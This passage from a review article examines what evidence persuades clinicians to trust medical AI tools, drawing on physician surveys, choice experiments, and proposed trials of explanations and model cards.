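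Explanations may help some clinicians more than others. In a study that Rosenbacke's team reviewed, Gaube and colleagues showed annotated X-rays to 223 doctors. The annotations improved the accuracy of doctors who were not radiologists but did not clearly help the radiologists. Neither group became more confident, so a survey of confidence would have missed the benefit. A hospital might therefore get more value from showing explanations to emergency doctors than to radiologists.

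### What clinicians say would persuade them

In surveys, clinicians usually rate evidence that a tool works above explanations of how it works, though the results depend heavily on how researchers ask. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 2,051 American physicians in 2026, according to TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI*. In the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 88% called validation of safety and efficacy critical for wider adoption, and 86% said the same of data privacy.

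Physicians have given similarly high ratings to almost every condition the AMA has asked about. Healio's *Physician enthusiasm for AI on the rise* (2025) reports that in the 2024 survey, 88% wanted a designated channel for feedback, 87% wanted assurances about privacy and 84% wanted the tools to work with their health record software. In 2023, 87% wanted not to be held liable for a model's errors. These percentages are too close to rank the conditions, and respondents can call every condition important without giving anything up.

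The answers about regulation are more informative because physicians had to rank the options. They ranked clear liability rules first in 2026, whereas increased oversight had come first in 2024. Doctors who can be sued for following a wrong recommendation, and perhaps also for ignoring a right one, have a good reason to hesitate, and explanations such as heat maps don't remove it.

In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 2,708 Chinese physicians to rank five qualities of a tool that prescribes drugs.

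| Quality | Average rank (1 is most important) |
|---|---|
| Expediency, such as fitting into clinical work and saving time | 1.9 |
| Vetted efficacy | 2.0 |
| Explainability | 3.5 |
| Governance and stewardship | 3.7 |
| Transparency | 3.8 |

About 48% considered it important that the developer had used data from patients like their own, and 39% wanted validation in Chinese patients. This is good evidence that doctors care about local relevance. Transparency ranked last, but 81% said they would need at least some technical details about a model's development before deciding whether to adopt it. Doctors may treat documentation as a minimum requirement and then choose between tools on other grounds.

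Zhang and colleagues also found that about half of the doctors wanted an explanation when the model's output conflicted with their own judgment. This is more practical than explaining every output. A sepsis tool could keep routine warnings short and show the reasons for a warning when a nurse dismisses it, although this wouldn't help when a nurse accepts a wrong warning.

Doctors in European surveys give validation similar weight. In *Future Medical Artificial Intelligence Application Requirements and Expectations of Physicians* (2021), 91% of 303 doctors at German university hospitals wanted a scientific evaluation before a hospital introduced an AI system. They split almost evenly on how much it mattered that people could not follow an algorithm's logic. *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (2024) reports that some Swedish breast radiologists wanted proof that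 the AI performed at least as well as a radiologist, and thorough local validation on their own clinic's mammography machines.

*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2024), a synthesis of interview studies, likewise found that some people put evaluation and validation ahead of explainability. Participants cited clinical trials, regulation, peer review and monitoring after launch as ways to show that a tool deserved trust. However, randomised trials may impress doctors only slightly more than cheaper observational studies. The intensive care doctors in Nagendran's study rated the importance of randomised trial evidence at 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for observational evidence.

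Convenience can matter more to clinicians than documentation, validation or explanations. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), 16 of 20 British clinicians said a tool had to be simple and work smoothly with their existing record system, or people would not use it. Nine said an explained recommendation would give them more confidence. Clinicians may therefore choose a mediocre sepsis model that appears automatically over a well-validated one that requires six extra clicks.

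Some clinicians would rather test a tool by using it. Those in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, expected to trust the AI more as they used it alongside their own judgement. This is a sensible precaution, but agreement with a doctor is weak evidence of accuracy. A model that always agrees adds nothing, and a doctor who rejects it whenever it disagrees will miss its most useful advice. Interviewees in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) wanted explanations that matched clinicians' own reasoning, which raises a similar problem because a vendor could satisfy them with a plausible explanation that does not match how the model works.

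### When people have to give something up

Choice experiments avoid some of the weaknesses of surveys by making people choose between tools that are each better in some way. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) reports one with members of the public. Their choices depended most on whether a physician remained responsible (46.8% of the weight), then on whether the AI's output came with an explanation (27.3%), and much less on the AI's performance (6.6%).

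The low figure for performance is misleading because every hypothetical AI system performed at least as well as a physician. Participants never had to accept a diagnosis less accurate than a physician's in return for an explanation, so performance could matter to them and still have little effect on their choices. The researchers acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have increased the weight of performance.

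*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) reports on two citizens' juries that weighed explanations against accuracy. The jurors gave less priority to explanations when having them meant less accuracy. The researchers contrast this with a survey by Diprose and colleagues, in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI but were not asked to give up any accuracy for it. Physicians may also have better reasons than patients to want explanations, because they have to justify their decisions and may be liable for them.

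Von Wedel and Hagist (2022), in *Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, asked German radiologists to choose between AI tools that differed in provider, application, effect on quality, time saved and price, but did not vary the explanation or the source of the evidence. A follow-up that varied both would be useful to hospitals. It could offer one tool that had passed a test on the hospital's own patients but gave no explanations, and another that explained every output but had only the vendor's test results. The radiologists' choices would show how much accuracy, time or money they would give up for local testing or for explanations.

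### From written cases to hospital wards

Nearly all of these experiments used written cases or stored images. Participants had no other patients waiting, could not harm anyone and knew that researchers would examine their answers, so they probably paid more attention to explanations than a nurse would on a night shift. But they also could not examine the patient or ask a colleague, either of which might have helped them catch bad advice.

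The experiments were also short, and some contained far more wrong advice than clinicians should see in practice. Half of the AI cases in Jabbour's experiment came from the biased model. On a ward, nurses might learn a tool's weaknesses over several months, or they might stop checking it because it is usually right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) gives some reason for concern because physicians in its experiments struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI's suggestions.

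The researchers in that study did not tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI, and they think the participants probably assumed that someone had. The radiologist in the CAIDX interviews made the same assumption. Researchers could study the effect of documentation with a simple experiment, telling one group that the tool had passed an independent test, another that nobody had tested it, and a third nothing about testing. If the third group behaved like the first, clinicians would be giving undocumented tools credit for tests that may never have taken place.

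Many studies also show clinicians the explanation last. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The researchers left at least 24 hours between stages, which makes earlier answers harder to remember but does not remove the effect of practice. Randomly giving half of the clinicians the explanation at the second stage would separate the effect of the explanation from that of practice.

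The most important missing comparison for documentation is between the same tool with and without a model card. Researchers should include both a strong model and a weak one, because average acceptance could hide a useful effect. Suppose 60% of hospital committees would buy each model without a card, but with cards 75% would buy the strong model and 30% the weak one. Average acceptance would fall from 60% to 52.5%, although the committees would be choosing much better.

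A hospital could run the comparison for explanations in real care by showing them on a randomly chosen half of its wards. It would need enough wrong outputs to see how staff respond to them. Detecting a change as large as the one in the worked example, from following 40% of wrong outputs to following 70%, would take about 40 wrong outputs per group, or about 200 outputs in total per group if the model is right 80% of the time. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 1,900 outputs per group with the same model, and more if a few clinicians made most of the decisions. A busy hospital could collect that many within months, provided it recorded what the tool advised, what the clinician did and the patient's eventual diagnosis.
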